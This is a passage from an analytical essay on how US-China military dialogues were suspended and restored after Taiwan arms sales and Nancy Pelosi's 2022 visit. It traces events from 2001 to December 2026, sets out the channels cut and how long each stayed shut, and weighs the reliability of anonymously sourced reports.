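Diplomatic relations recovered faster than military ones. On 28 June Powell and Tang spoke by phone for the first time, mainly about Iraq. Powell said the earlier difficulties were in the past and accepted an invitation to visit China. Rumsfeld did not resume the Defense Consultative Talks, the senior defence dialogue, until late 2002, more than a year and a half after the collision. By then Hu Jintao had visited Washington and Bush had received Jiang in Texas. After the Belgrade bombing, when Beijing was holding back, the same talks had resumed in under nine months.

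Visits by senior officers increased gradually. Rumsfeld received China's new defence minister, Cao Gangchuan, in 2003, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff went to China in January 2004. But in September 2005 Admiral William Fallon, the American commander in the Pacific, still described military contacts as "exceedingly limited".

Rumsfeld visited China in October 2005, four and a half years after the collision and five years after the last visit by a US defence secretary. The PLA had long wanted him to come because it saw the visit as marking the full resumption of military relations. That is strong evidence that Washington was the more reluctant side by then, though the PLA may also have turned down individual American requests in the intervening years. In July 2006 General Guo Boxiong, the PLA's highest-ranking officer, made the first visit to the United States by someone in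 his position since 1998.

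## What happens to talks when Washington sells arms to Taiwan?

General Guo Boxiong's 2006 tour of the United States helped restore senior military visits. In January 2008 he hosted Admiral Timothy Keating, the US commander in the Pacific, and demanded that the United States stop selling arms to Taiwan. Washington announced a large arms package that October, and the PLA suspended part of the exchange programme in response. It suspended exchanges again after another package in 2010.

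When the PLA suspended exchanges in 2008 and 2010, the White House had already notified Congress of the arms sales and could not easily retreat. In 2026 Chinese officials reportedly began to apply pressure earlier, before the president had decided on a sale. According to unnamed sources, they withheld an invitation to a senior Pentagon official while President Donald Trump considered a new package, and in September they threatened to call off a summit.

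### October 2008

The George W. Bush administration notified Congress on 3 October 2008 of sales worth about $6.5 billion, including Patriot missiles and Apache attack helicopters. A PLA delegation had finished a visit to US Pacific Command the day before. Kan records that the PLA then suspended "some" military exchanges. Other cooperation continued, and in January 2009 the two navies coordinated operations against pirates off Somalia.

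David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, went to Beijing in mid-December 2008 to restart the exchanges and failed. He returned at the end of February 2009, nearly five months after the notification, and this time the PLA held the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) with him. He called his meetings the best talks he had experienced. The arms package was the same on both trips, but Barack Obama had become president in between. Beijing may have wanted a fresh start with a new administration, or the PLA may have decided it had made its point.

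At that meeting the PLA also complained about American "obstacles" to military relations, and its officers repeated the complaints for years. Besides arms sales, the list came to include US reconnaissance off China's coast, a fiscal year 2000 law restricting contacts with the PLA, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. When General George Casey, the US Army's chief of staff, heard the list in Beijing that August, he answered that it was hard to build a relationship with people who always began by blaming the United States.

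The more senior Defense Consultative Talks resumed in June 2009, almost nine months after the sale. In July, at the first Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the two governments said that military contacts had "resumed". The PLA reluctantly sent a rear admiral to that meeting after American pressure.

General Xu Caihou, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, toured the United States that autumn. He and Defense Secretary Robert Gates agreed on a programme for 2010 that included visits to China by Gates and by Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a visit to the United States by the PLA's chief of general staff, Chen Bingde. None of the three visits took place until 2011.

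### January 2010 and the refusal of Gates

On 29 January 2010 the Obama administration notified Congress of another package, worth about $6.4 billion. It included Patriot missiles, Black Hawk helicopters and two minehunting ships. The PLA suspended exchanges again, and the Pentagon complained of "continued politicization".

Some military contact continued during the suspension. In April a Pentagon official went to Beijing to discuss Americans missing from past wars. In May Admiral Robert Willard, Keating's successor, and an assistant secretary of defence went to Beijing for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. They met Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, who complained about the obstacles. The PLA turned down an offer of briefings on two American policy reviews, one of them on nuclear weapons. So senior American officers could still enter China, at least as part of a larger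 civilian-led delegation.

Gates had hoped to visit China in early June, around a security conference in Singapore, but Beijing replied that the time was not convenient. On the way to Singapore, he told reporters that the PLA seemed less interested in military ties than China's political leaders were. In his speech there, he argued that the latest arms sale was a poor reason to stop talking, since Washington had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, and that interrupting military contacts would not change American policy.

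The two militaries had dangerous encounters whether or not their defence officials were meeting. PLA fighters intercepted American aircraft at unusually close range during 2010, the year of the suspension, as the Pentagon later told Congress. Chinese ships had also harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009, within a week of Sedney's successful talks.

The talks resumed gradually, and the PLA was slow to acknowledge this. In September 2010, eight months after the sale, it received Michael Schiffer, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, but described the meeting as merely "working-level". The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) plenary followed in Honolulu in October. The Defense Consultative Talks took place in Washington on 10 December, more than ten months after the sale.

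Gates finally reached Beijing on 9 January 2011. Kan writes that the PLA invited him partly to improve the atmosphere for President Hu Jintao's state visit to the White House ten days later. Just before the trip, Schiffer set out the American view that military contacts should be neither a reward nor a punishment. During the visit, the PLA test-flew its new J-20 fighter. According to Gates, Hu seemed surprised by the flight and assured him that it had nothing to do with the visit. If Hu really was surprised, that lends some support to Gates's complaint about a gap between the PLA and China's political leaders.

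### September 2011

The next big package, in September 2011, was worth about $5.9 billion, less than 10 percent smaller than the 2010 package. Most of the money was for upgrading F-16 fighters Taiwan already owned. Taiwan had also asked for new F-16s, but the Obama administration did not offer them.

In 2011, Beijing protested and postponed some exchanges, but it announced no general suspension. Kan lists cycles of suspension after the notifications of October 2008 and January 2010, but none for 2011. Her chronology shows no visits or talks between 8 September and 7 December. That gap is consistent with postponements, though it could also mean that few exchanges were planned that autumn.

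On 7 December, eleven weeks after the notification, Ma Xiaotian hosted Michele Flournoy, the under secretary of defence for policy, in Beijing for the Defense Consultative Talks. They agreed to further senior visits and to exercises in disaster relief and fighting piracy. The PLA raised its usual obstacles, and the meeting produced no breakthrough. Two months later Xi Jinping, then vice president, visited the Pentagon and received full military honours, including a 19-gun salute.

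The value of the sales cannot explain why Beijing reacted so differently in 2010 and 2011. The type of weapon may have mattered more, since upgrading old aircraft adds less to Taiwan's forces than supplying new ones would. Xi's trip also gave Beijing a reason to keep military relations stable that winter, much as Hu's had a year earlier.

### July and November 2024

On 17 July 2024 China suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, a dialogue run by diplomats, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that Washington had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated Chinese objections and had badly damaged the political atmosphere for the talks. In June the United States had announced one such sale, of attack drones and munitions worth about $360 million. Lin said China would still discuss arms control if the United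 States respected China's core interests and created the conditions for dialogue.

Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States. He said this approach undermined stability and made an arms race more likely.

Beijing gave up little, since the consultations had already stalled when Lin spoke. The military channels that had been disrupted in 2008 and 2010 stayed open. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore at the end of May, and the regional commanders held their first video call in September. Nuclear weapons returned to the agenda in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, according to The Korea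 Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A three-way statement falls well short of regular talks between American and Chinese arms control officials.

In late October 2024 Washington approved further arms sales to Taiwan: air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion and radars worth up to $828 million. About three weeks later Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence officials in Laos. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first pause in high-level military talks in a year. A senior American defence official told reporters anonymously that Beijing had cited the arms sales.

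The official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had in recent years also blamed its refusals to talk on American sanctions, the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The changing explanations give some reason for doubt, but they do not prove that any one of them is false. Each of these did anger Beijing, and the October sales were recent and fairly large. The official also had an interest in presenting the refusal as a Chinese habit rather than a consequence of American policy.

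China may have had other motives. The Biden administration had two months left, so Dong had little to gain from a meeting. He was also China's third defence minister in three years, during a purge of the PLA for corruption, and his office is largely ceremonial. In any case, other talks continued. Xi discussed Taiwan with Biden in Peru the same week, and the PLA attended that month's annual MMCA meeting. The official could not say whether a wider suspension would follow.

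The talks between regional commanders then lapsed for two years, until Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada in September 2026. The Korea Times calls the lapse a freeze but gives no cause. The freeze began well before the record arms package of December 2025, so that package cannot have started it.

### The record package of December 2025

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest until then, which included missiles, drones, artillery and aircraft parts. By March 2026 Trump had approved more arms for Taiwan in his second term than Biden had in four years, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Sources* (2026).

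Beijing reportedly responded by halting discussions about a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy and the Pentagon's most senior policy official. Flournoy held the same post when she went to Beijing in 2009 and 2011, so a visit by Colby would be a normal part of defence relations.

The package was far larger than those of 2008 and 2010, but Beijing did not suspend military exchanges in general. Defence policy talks took place in Washington the same month, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026), which does not say whether they came before or after the announcement. The number of meetings grew over the following year.

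### The $14 billion package and the Colby visit

Officials were soon preparing an even larger sale, worth about $14 billion, which would be the biggest ever for Taiwan. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said in March 2026 that it consisted mainly of Patriot PAC-3 and NASAMS air defence missiles and needed only Trump's approval to be announced. Another $6 billion in weapons was waiting. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* also lists an automated command system and an all-round radar in the $14 billion package.

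Xi had told Trump in February to handle arms sales with "prudence". The same unnamed sources said the administration kept the package quiet because Trump was about to visit Beijing, and that it might announce the package after he returned. The trip was postponed from the end of March to mid-May, and Trump came back without approving the sale.

Two contradictory accounts of Colby's plans appeared in May, both from unnamed sources. Harici's *China delays Pentagon policy chief’s visit* reported that he had discussed a summer visit with Chinese officials, who signalled that they could not approve it until Trump decided on the $14 billion package. This is the clearest reported case of conditional access, in which one government withholds a visit until the other settles a disputed question. However, The Star's *Will US defence strategy architect Colby pave the way* (2026) reported that the South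 China Morning Post's sources expected Colby to lead a delegation to Beijing within weeks to prepare for a visit by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

The accounts may describe two sides of the same negotiation, with the Pentagon planning a trip that Beijing had not approved. Colby did not go in the following weeks. In August, Politico's sources said he had spent months trying to get an invitation and had asked colleagues to raise it in meetings with Chinese officials. He particularly wanted to speak at the PLA's National Defence University, according to a Russian summary of the Politico story (Шафирко, 2026, *Заместитель Хегсета не может добиться приглашения в Китай*).

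That later report makes it more likely that Beijing was withholding an invitation, but it is weaker evidence of the reason. The link to the arms package comes from unnamed sources whose nationalities are also undisclosed, and the Chinese government has not publicly confirmed it. Beijing might also have had reservations about Colby himself, a main author of the Pentagon's defence strategy, or about giving him a platform at a military university.

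Chinese officials were willing to talk to Colby elsewhere. On 23 July he received Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon, as Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. A few days later Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years". Hegseth had also been to Beijing in May, as part of Trump's delegation. Beijing withheld a separate visit by Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, while letting much other contact go ahead.

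Delaying talks does Beijing little harm compared with suspending them, because it can say that the two sides are still arranging dates. American officials cannot easily show what would end the delay.

### Why Trump held the package back

Trump, who had to approve the package, gave the best evidence that he connected the sale with his dealings with Beijing. In a television interview around the time of the May summit, he said that arms sales to Taiwan could be "a very good negotiating chip".

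The US Navy gave a different explanation for the pause, saying the United States needed to keep munitions for its war with Iran, which had begun in late February. The Japan Times reported that other officials also checked whether American stockpiles were large enough for operations there, according to UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*. The concern is plausible because the package consists largely of air defence missiles, which American forces need against Iranian attacks. But Washington usually delivers weapons years after it approves a sale, so a shortage in 2026 is a better reason to delay deliveries than approval.

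The explanations could all be true. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June only that the package was under review. Chen Ming-chi, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, later said that Washington had to weigh "many factors", including the war in the Middle East. Analysts told Reuters that American administrations have timed arms approvals around important meetings with Beijing for decades. Trump may therefore have chosen to wait even if China made no specific threat.

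### The threat to cancel the September summit

Xi was due at the White House on 24 September 2026. In August, some American politicians and analysts who favour a tougher line on China pressed Trump to approve the arms package before the visit. Observers warned that Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use the package to put pressure on Beijing, according to The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026).

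On 12 September the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that China had told Washington it would cancel the leaders' meeting if the United States approved any new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. Kyodo cited several unnamed sources familiar with relations between the two countries (*China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, The Straits Times, 2026). Beijing had not yet officially confirmed that Xi would go, so it could have withdrawn without publicly cancelling anything.

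The report is more specific than those about Colby, since it gives an act, a deadline and a consequence. It also has several sources, which makes it stronger unless they all got the story from the same person. But neither government had confirmed the threat on the record. One of Kyodo's sources said that China was being cooperative and was not obstructing dialogue, and the meeting between Paparo and Yang in Canada the same month is consistent with that. Yang heads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait. Beijing was apparently willing to let the general who would direct operations around Taiwan meet his American counterpart while it threatened to keep Xi at home.

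Threatening to cancel a summit was stronger than threatening to cancel a defence dialogue because Trump wanted the summit more. According to Kyodo, he was keen to show diplomatic achievements before the congressional elections in November. But cancelling would also have put at risk what Xi wanted from the meeting, including a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country.

Trump approved no new package before the meeting, and Xi came to Washington as planned. Nobody can tell from this whether Xi would really have stayed away, or whether the warning affected a president who was already holding the package back. ("Does cutting off talks change US policy?" takes up the second question.)

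### The position in December 2026

The arms package stayed on hold after the summit. The day after Kyodo's condition lapsed, Trump could approve the sale without endangering that meeting, but he and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reported on 26 September that analysts thought Washington might hold off for that reason. Three days later the package was still on hold, although Taiwan's defence minister insisted that American arms sales were unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

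In early October an unnamed senior American official told Bloomberg that Trump would decide "quite quickly" on the $14 billion arms sale, according to UNN's *Taiwan is awaiting Trump's decision on a $14 billion arms sale* (2026). Another unnamed official told The Japan Times that the administration had become much more likely to divide the package into smaller ones. Several small notifications would give Beijing more occasions to protest, though with less to protest about each time.

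By mid-November Trump had still not decided on the arms package. Chen said on the record that the timing was "very much up to" Trump and that approval could be "just a matter of time", either as a single package or in parts. Chen did not expect the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress to affect the timing. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week. *Taiwan's Fate*, a Fair Observer commentary published after the meeting, still described the package as one Trump was expected to send to Congress.

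The two militaries continued to expand their contacts. They held their November talks on crisis communications and maritime safety, and were working on an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had disclosed after Xi's September visit. Progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, so not every delay was due to Chinese reluctance.

Stephen Orlins, then president of the American non-profit National Committee on United States-China Relations, told a conference in Hainan on 6 November that Hegseth and Paparo could soon visit China. International Business Times UK noted that neither government had confirmed this. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had spent months preparing separate visits by Hegseth and Colby.

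No public report up to 3 December shows that the $14 billion package was approved or that Colby visited China. On 1 December Colby told an audience in Washington that he spoke directly and firmly with his Chinese counterparts, and that the United States did not seek to strangle their country. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year within days.

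## What did Beijing cut after Pelosi's 2022 visit, and how did the talks return?

Beijing issued its longest list of cuts on 5 August 2022, two days after House speaker Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan. It halted three military dialogues and five kinds of civilian cooperation. The two governments were discussing climate change again by mid-November, but their regional commanders did not speak until September 2024. A Chinese balloon over the United States and a dispute over American sanctions on China's defence minister delayed the resumption of talks.

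### The visit

The two governments had been talking more that summer. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in person for the first time in June. In early July General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a video call with his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng. Two days later Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Bali for more than five hours, and they agreed to cooperate more on climate change and public health.

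On 19 July the *Financial Times* reported that Pelosi would go to Taiwan. Xi Jinping reportedly asked Joe Biden on 28 July to find a way to stop her (Glaser 2022, *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*). Biden replied that Congress was an independent branch of government and that Pelosi would decide for herself. She landed on 2 August, the first House speaker to visit in 25 years.

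The PLA fired at least five ballistic missiles over Taiwan and sent dozens of ships and aircraft across the centre line of the strait. Beijing also halted imports of more than 2,000 Taiwanese food products and imposed sanctions on Pelosi. Shattuck (2026) notes in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* that Beijing reacted much more mildly when Newt Gingrich, an earlier House speaker, visited Taiwan in 1997.

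### What the eight measures stopped

*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures China took in response to Pelosi's visit. China cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), talks between theatre commanders, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, and counternarcotics.

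The military dialogues were already faltering before Pelosi's trip. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023) reports that in July the PLA canceled a phone call between the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the commander of China's Southern Theater Command. Beijing's first measure therefore ended efforts to arrange the kind of call the PLA had just refused to hold. According to the same report, the two militaries met regularly under the MMCA only from 1998 to 2020. The DPCT was the more dependable of the two scheduled dialogues.

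Glaser writes that all three military meetings were planned for the second half of 2022. Yeung noted in the CNN report *China suspends cooperation with US on range of issues* that the governments had not announced dates for the calls and meetings between defence leaders.

The Pentagon said China violated the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) by canceling the maritime talks. The agreement lets a side that cannot take part say so in writing, so whether China violated it depends on whether a government that stays away in protest counts as unable to attend.

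Climate cooperation had produced more. A deal between Xi and Barack Obama in November 2014 helped bring about the Paris agreement a year later, in which nearly every country promised to try to limit its emissions. Another US-China deal eased the UN climate talks in Glasgow in 2021. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) reports that the two countries together produce almost 40 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, had visited China twice in 2021, when no other cabinet-level member of the administration had gone.

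Counternarcotics work mostly concerned fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In 2019 China put all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control. Traffickers then switched to shipping the chemicals used to make them, often to Mexico. China had promised both the Trump and Biden administrations that it would help, but Washington kept complaining that it was slow to follow through, The Diplomat noted when Beijing announced the cuts.

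The three remaining items covered police and legal work. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, but under an agreement signed in 2000 each can ask the other for evidence and witness statements in criminal cases. They had also made some progress on individual cases, such as in late 2021, when three Americans whom China had barred from leaving were able to go home. A State Department official said at the time that Beijing had become more willing to discuss such exit bans and the return of Chinese migrants. The Diplomat inferred that the suspension of legal cooperation would end those discussions too, but exit bans are not on the Foreign Ministry's list.

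### "Cancel" and "suspend"

Like the English version, the Chinese text uses one verb for the military items (*quxiao*, to cancel) and another for the rest (*zanting*, to pause). Both verbs appear in *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, a translation by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. The Diplomat took "suspending" as a hint that the civilian cooperation might return and considered the cancellations more dangerous.

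Ordinary usage partly explains the difference in wording, because officials cancel a meeting but suspend continuing work. It does not explain why the ministry suspended the climate talks instead of cancelling them. Beijing may have wanted to make those talks easier to resume, and they did restart first.

The ministry's choice between "cancelled" and "suspended" was otherwise a poor guide to what happened. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), which Beijing had cancelled, resumed about six months before the first large flight of returned migrants, even though Beijing had only suspended cooperation on repatriation. All eight measures were in effect suspensions, though the announcement gave no date for restoring any of them.

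The word "cancel" helped the Chinese Defence Ministry play down the damage. In December 2022 its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said China had cancelled three exchanges and that working-level communication between the two militaries had "never been interrupted", according to CGTN's *U.S. should take sincere actions to resume dialogue with China* (2022). In August, however, an unnamed military expert had told Global Times that even working-level communication was gone and that senior calls were therefore out of the question.

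American records support the expert more than the spokesman. The Pentagon lists no recurring exchanges with the PLA in 2022. It does list a September briefing in which China's defence attaché in Washington explained Beijing's new policy paper on Taiwan to a deputy assistant secretary. In return, the Pentagon briefed the attaché on its own defence strategy. Tan's claim is true if "working level" means embassy officers, but the officers who discuss safety at sea had stopped meeting.

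### What Beijing left off the list

Beijing did not announce any cut to contact between Biden and Xi. On 12 August Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, confirmed that the two leaders had discussed meeting in person and had told their staffs to arrange it (White House, *On the Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). They met in Bali on 14 November.

Diplomats also kept working. Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng summoned the American ambassador on the night Pelosi arrived, and the White House summoned China's ambassador two days later. Both summonses were protests, but each government could still get a message to the other immediately. Blinken and Wang met in New York in September. Haenle and Sher (2022), in *How Pelosi's Taiwan Visit Has Set a New Status Quo*, saw reason for optimism because these political channels had survived, and leaders and diplomats had settled the 2001 aircraft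 collision.

Economic talks also continued. On 26 August the two governments agreed to let American regulators inspect the audits of Chinese companies listed in the United States, after arguing about it for fifteen years. Without an agreement, more than 250 companies worth $1.3 trillion might have had to leave American stock exchanges from 2024.

Beijing's list of cuts also left out the senior military channels, but they did not work. On the day of the announcement, White House spokesman John Kirby said he believed very senior officers would still be able to talk, according to Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). Politico reported the same day that Chinese commanders had not returned several calls from Austin and Milley that week, according to Ng and Liu's *Higher risk of accidental clash as China suspends US defence dialogue*. The Pentagon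 later recorded that the PLA refused both men's August requests to talk over the defence telephone link, and another from Milley in December.

A week after the cuts, Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at a Washington research institute, listed four senior channels as "possibly still functioning": those between the two presidents, their top security advisers, the defence ministers and the military chiefs (Xue, 2022, *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*). It turned out that the PLA would not take calls on the two military channels, though the equipment presumably still worked.

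On 8 August, Wu Qian, another Defence Ministry spokesman, responded to the reports of unreturned calls but did not deny them. He said that "communication needs sincerity" and accused Washington of creating crises while claiming to manage them (Jiang 2022, *China's Defense Ministry defends cancellation of military talks*).

The PLA also declined to hold the Crisis Communications Working Group, which had existed only since 2020. The public list of eight measures did not include this refusal, so it understated how much military contact had stopped.

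The two countries' defence ministers, Austin and Wei, still met in Cambodia on 22 November, eight days after the presidents' meeting in Bali. Shattuck writes that the three cancelled meetings kept American defence leaders from communicating with their Chinese counterparts "for years", which is accurate for the three dialogues but too strong for the relationship as a whole.

### Did Beijing choose what Biden valued most?

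The Diplomat argued that China had cut contact on the Biden administration's top priorities and spared trade, arguably China's own top priority. Shattuck likewise describes the measures as aimed at Biden's agenda for cooperation. Much of the list fits this view. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing about 70,000 Americans a year. Biden had made tackling climate change a central aim of his presidency. His officials often spoke of building "guardrails" to keep competition with China from turning into war, and Blinken gave priority to crisis communications in his speech on China policy that May.

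The military cuts are weaker evidence that Beijing chose what to cut with Biden's wishes in mind. It had cut the same kind of contact over arms sales under George W. Bush and Obama, so it could have done so again without considering what Biden wanted. It also gave up little, because one of the dialogues had become irregular and another had not yet led to a call.

Biden also valued direct contact with Xi, perhaps more than anything Beijing cut, and Beijing kept that contact open. If Beijing had wanted only to hurt him, it could have refused the Bali meeting.

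China had its own interests in the channels it kept. Knickmeyer and colleagues observed that Beijing hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. Some of Biden's officials favoured this, but the PLA's exercises made the White House wary of looking weak, and Biden did not lift them. The audit agreement mattered to both countries, but Chinese companies would be penalised if it failed.

The list is therefore better explained as a set of things that Washington wanted and Beijing could do without for a while. The climate talks fit this explanation least well, because Beijing took part in them partly for its standing with poorer countries, and American officials quickly used the suspension against it. Kirby said China was "punishing the whole world" (The Washington Times, 2022). The ministry did not explain how it chose the eight items, so its reasoning has to be inferred from what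 it cut and what it kept.

### The balloon

The Bali meeting was meant to start a recovery. Biden and Xi agreed that Blinken would visit Beijing to follow up, and he was due to leave on 3 February 2023. The day before, the Pentagon announced it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon over the northern United States. China's Foreign Ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, and that the wind had blown it off course.

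Blinken postponed his trip a few hours before he was due to leave. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Austin immediately asked to speak to Wei, and the PLA refused. Some days later, the Chinese Defence Ministry said that the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Within two days, Washington had postponed Blinken's trip to Beijing, the most important diplomatic visit of the season, and Beijing had declined an urgent military call. Blinken could still discuss the balloon in person two weeks later, when he met Wang, by then the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, in Munich. But Austin had no comparable way to reach Wei.

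The military channels had already been shut for six months when the balloon appeared. The balloon probably removed a chance to reopen them, since Blinken would have used the Beijing trip he postponed to ask for that. He went on 18 June, four and a half months late, and raised the military talks repeatedly, but said afterwards that China had not agreed to restore them.

Meanwhile, the PLA became harder to reach. By June 2023 it had declined two requests from Austin to talk to Wei and ignored requests from the head of Indo-Pacific Command to speak to three theatre commanders, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. It also ignored proposals to hold the DPCT, the MMCA talks and a meeting of the crisis communications group. China's defence attaché in Washington, who had given the Taiwan briefing the previous September, turned down several invitations.

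The PLA could still make contact when it needed help. In April 2023, when fighting broke out in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, it asked the American military for help getting Chinese diplomats out, and the Pentagon gave it evacuation routes to the coast. In June, officials from both countries' defence ministries attended an American-organised meeting in Cairo of experts from the five recognised nuclear powers.

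### The sanctions on Li Shangfu

On 12 March 2023 China appointed General Li Shangfu as defence minister. The United States had sanctioned him in September 2018, when he ran the PLA department that buys weapons. The department had bought Su-35 fighters and equipment for S-400 air defence missiles from Russia, and an American law penalises large purchases from the Russian arms industry. The sanctions barred Li from visiting the United States and from using its financial system.

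Washington said none of this prevented Li from meeting Austin in another country. Beijing said the United States had to show sincerity and correct its mistakes before the ministers could talk. In late May, Beijing formally turned down an American proposal for a meeting at the annual security conference in Singapore. Austin and Li shook hands at the opening dinner but had no real discussion.

Asked in May whether he would lift the sanctions on Li, Biden said the matter was under negotiation. The State Department then said it had no plan to lift them, and they stayed in place.

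The sanctions on Li cannot explain most of the silence. The PLA had closed the talks seven months before his appointment. It had also refused calls to Wei, who was under no such sanctions, and ignored requests to speak to theatre commanders. Beijing kept citing other grievances too. The Pentagon's 2023 report lists American military activity in the western Pacific and American policy on Taiwan, alongside the sanctions, as China's stated reasons for the "negative atmosphere". Still, the sanctions gave Beijing a reason that many officials in other countries could understand, since few governments would send a minister to negotiate with a country that had blacklisted him.

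The obstacle went away without an American concession. Li disappeared from public view at the end of August 2023, and China removed him on 24 October, later accusing him of corruption. Three weeks after the removal, the presidents agreed to restore the military talks. His departure probably made that easier, but Beijing agreed before it had named his successor, Dong Jun, at the end of December.

In October 2023, while the talks were still suspended, the Pentagon said Chinese pilots had made more than 180 dangerous interceptions of American surveillance aircraft in two years, according to The Washington Times (2023). That period began almost a year before Pelosi's trip, so the figure is not evidence that closing the talks made the flights more dangerous. But the interceptions gave the two militaries plenty to discuss at the maritime safety meetings, which Beijing had cut off.

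### How long each track was shut

The table counts from 5 August 2022 to the first resumed talks, or in the case of migrants to the first large return flight.

| Channel | Verb used in 2022 | First resumed contact | Months shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspend | Mid-November 2022 | About 3 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancel | January 2024 | 17 |
| Counternarcotics | Suspend | January 2024 | Almost 18 |
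| MMCA talks | Cancel | April 2024 | 20 |
| Return of migrants | Suspend | Late June 2024 | Almost 23 |
| Theatre commanders' talks | Cancel | September 2024 | 25 |
| Legal assistance and transnational crime | Suspend | No clear date | Unclear |

### Climate returns first

Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, resumed their talks at the UN climate conference in Egypt after Biden and Xi agreed to it in Bali. Washington made no public concession in return. The timing suggests that Beijing moved quickly because the conference was already under way, and China would have found it awkward to refuse to speak to the other large polluter in front of countries that wanted more action on climate change.

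Kerry did not return to Beijing until July 2023. He and Xie met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, early that November. They published a statement on the eve of the next presidential summit, in which they supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and restarted a joint working group on cutting emissions. The talks had resumed about three months after Beijing suspended them, but the two sides took fifteen months from the suspension to produce a new joint programme.

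### The Woodside summit and the military talks

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. In its account of the summit, which Shattuck quotes, the US government welcomed the return of high-level military communication, the DPCT, the MMCA meetings and telephone calls between theatre commanders. It also welcomed renewed cooperation against drugs and mentioned government talks on AI (for their later history, see "What AI channels exist, and how have they fared?").

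All three cancelled military dialogues were on that list. Eleven months earlier, Tan had said that Washington could not expect full dialogue while it was damaging China's interests, and Chinese spokesmen had repeatedly told Washington to respect those interests regarding Taiwan. Biden repeated existing American policy at Woodside. He did not announce a limit on arms sales or promise to discourage visits by members of Congress.

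Xi had other reasons to want a successful trip. China's economy was weak and foreign investment was falling, and he dined with American business executives on the evening of the summit. Beijing may have reopened the military talks in exchange for the summit, because Xi wanted the meeting and Biden wanted the talks to come out of it. Neither government has described it that way.

General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli of the PLA's Joint Staff Department on 21 December. The DPCT met in Washington on 8 and 9 January 2024, fifteen months later than Beijing might have held it under its original plans for late 2022. Officers met in Honolulu in early April to discuss safety at sea under the MMCA, and Austin spoke to Dong by video on 16 April.

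On 23 May, three days after Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president, the PLA began two days of large exercises around the island. Dong still met Austin in Singapore on 31 May, and the restored military channels stayed open when Beijing suspended the arms control consultations in July.

Talks between the theatre commanders took the longest to resume. Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan spoke in September 2024, ten months after the presidents agreed to the call, so presidential approval was evidently not enough to restore a channel at once. Some of the delay may have been ordinary scheduling, since both commands got new commanders in 2024, but Beijing could also decide when each promised contact took place.

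### Drugs and the police institute

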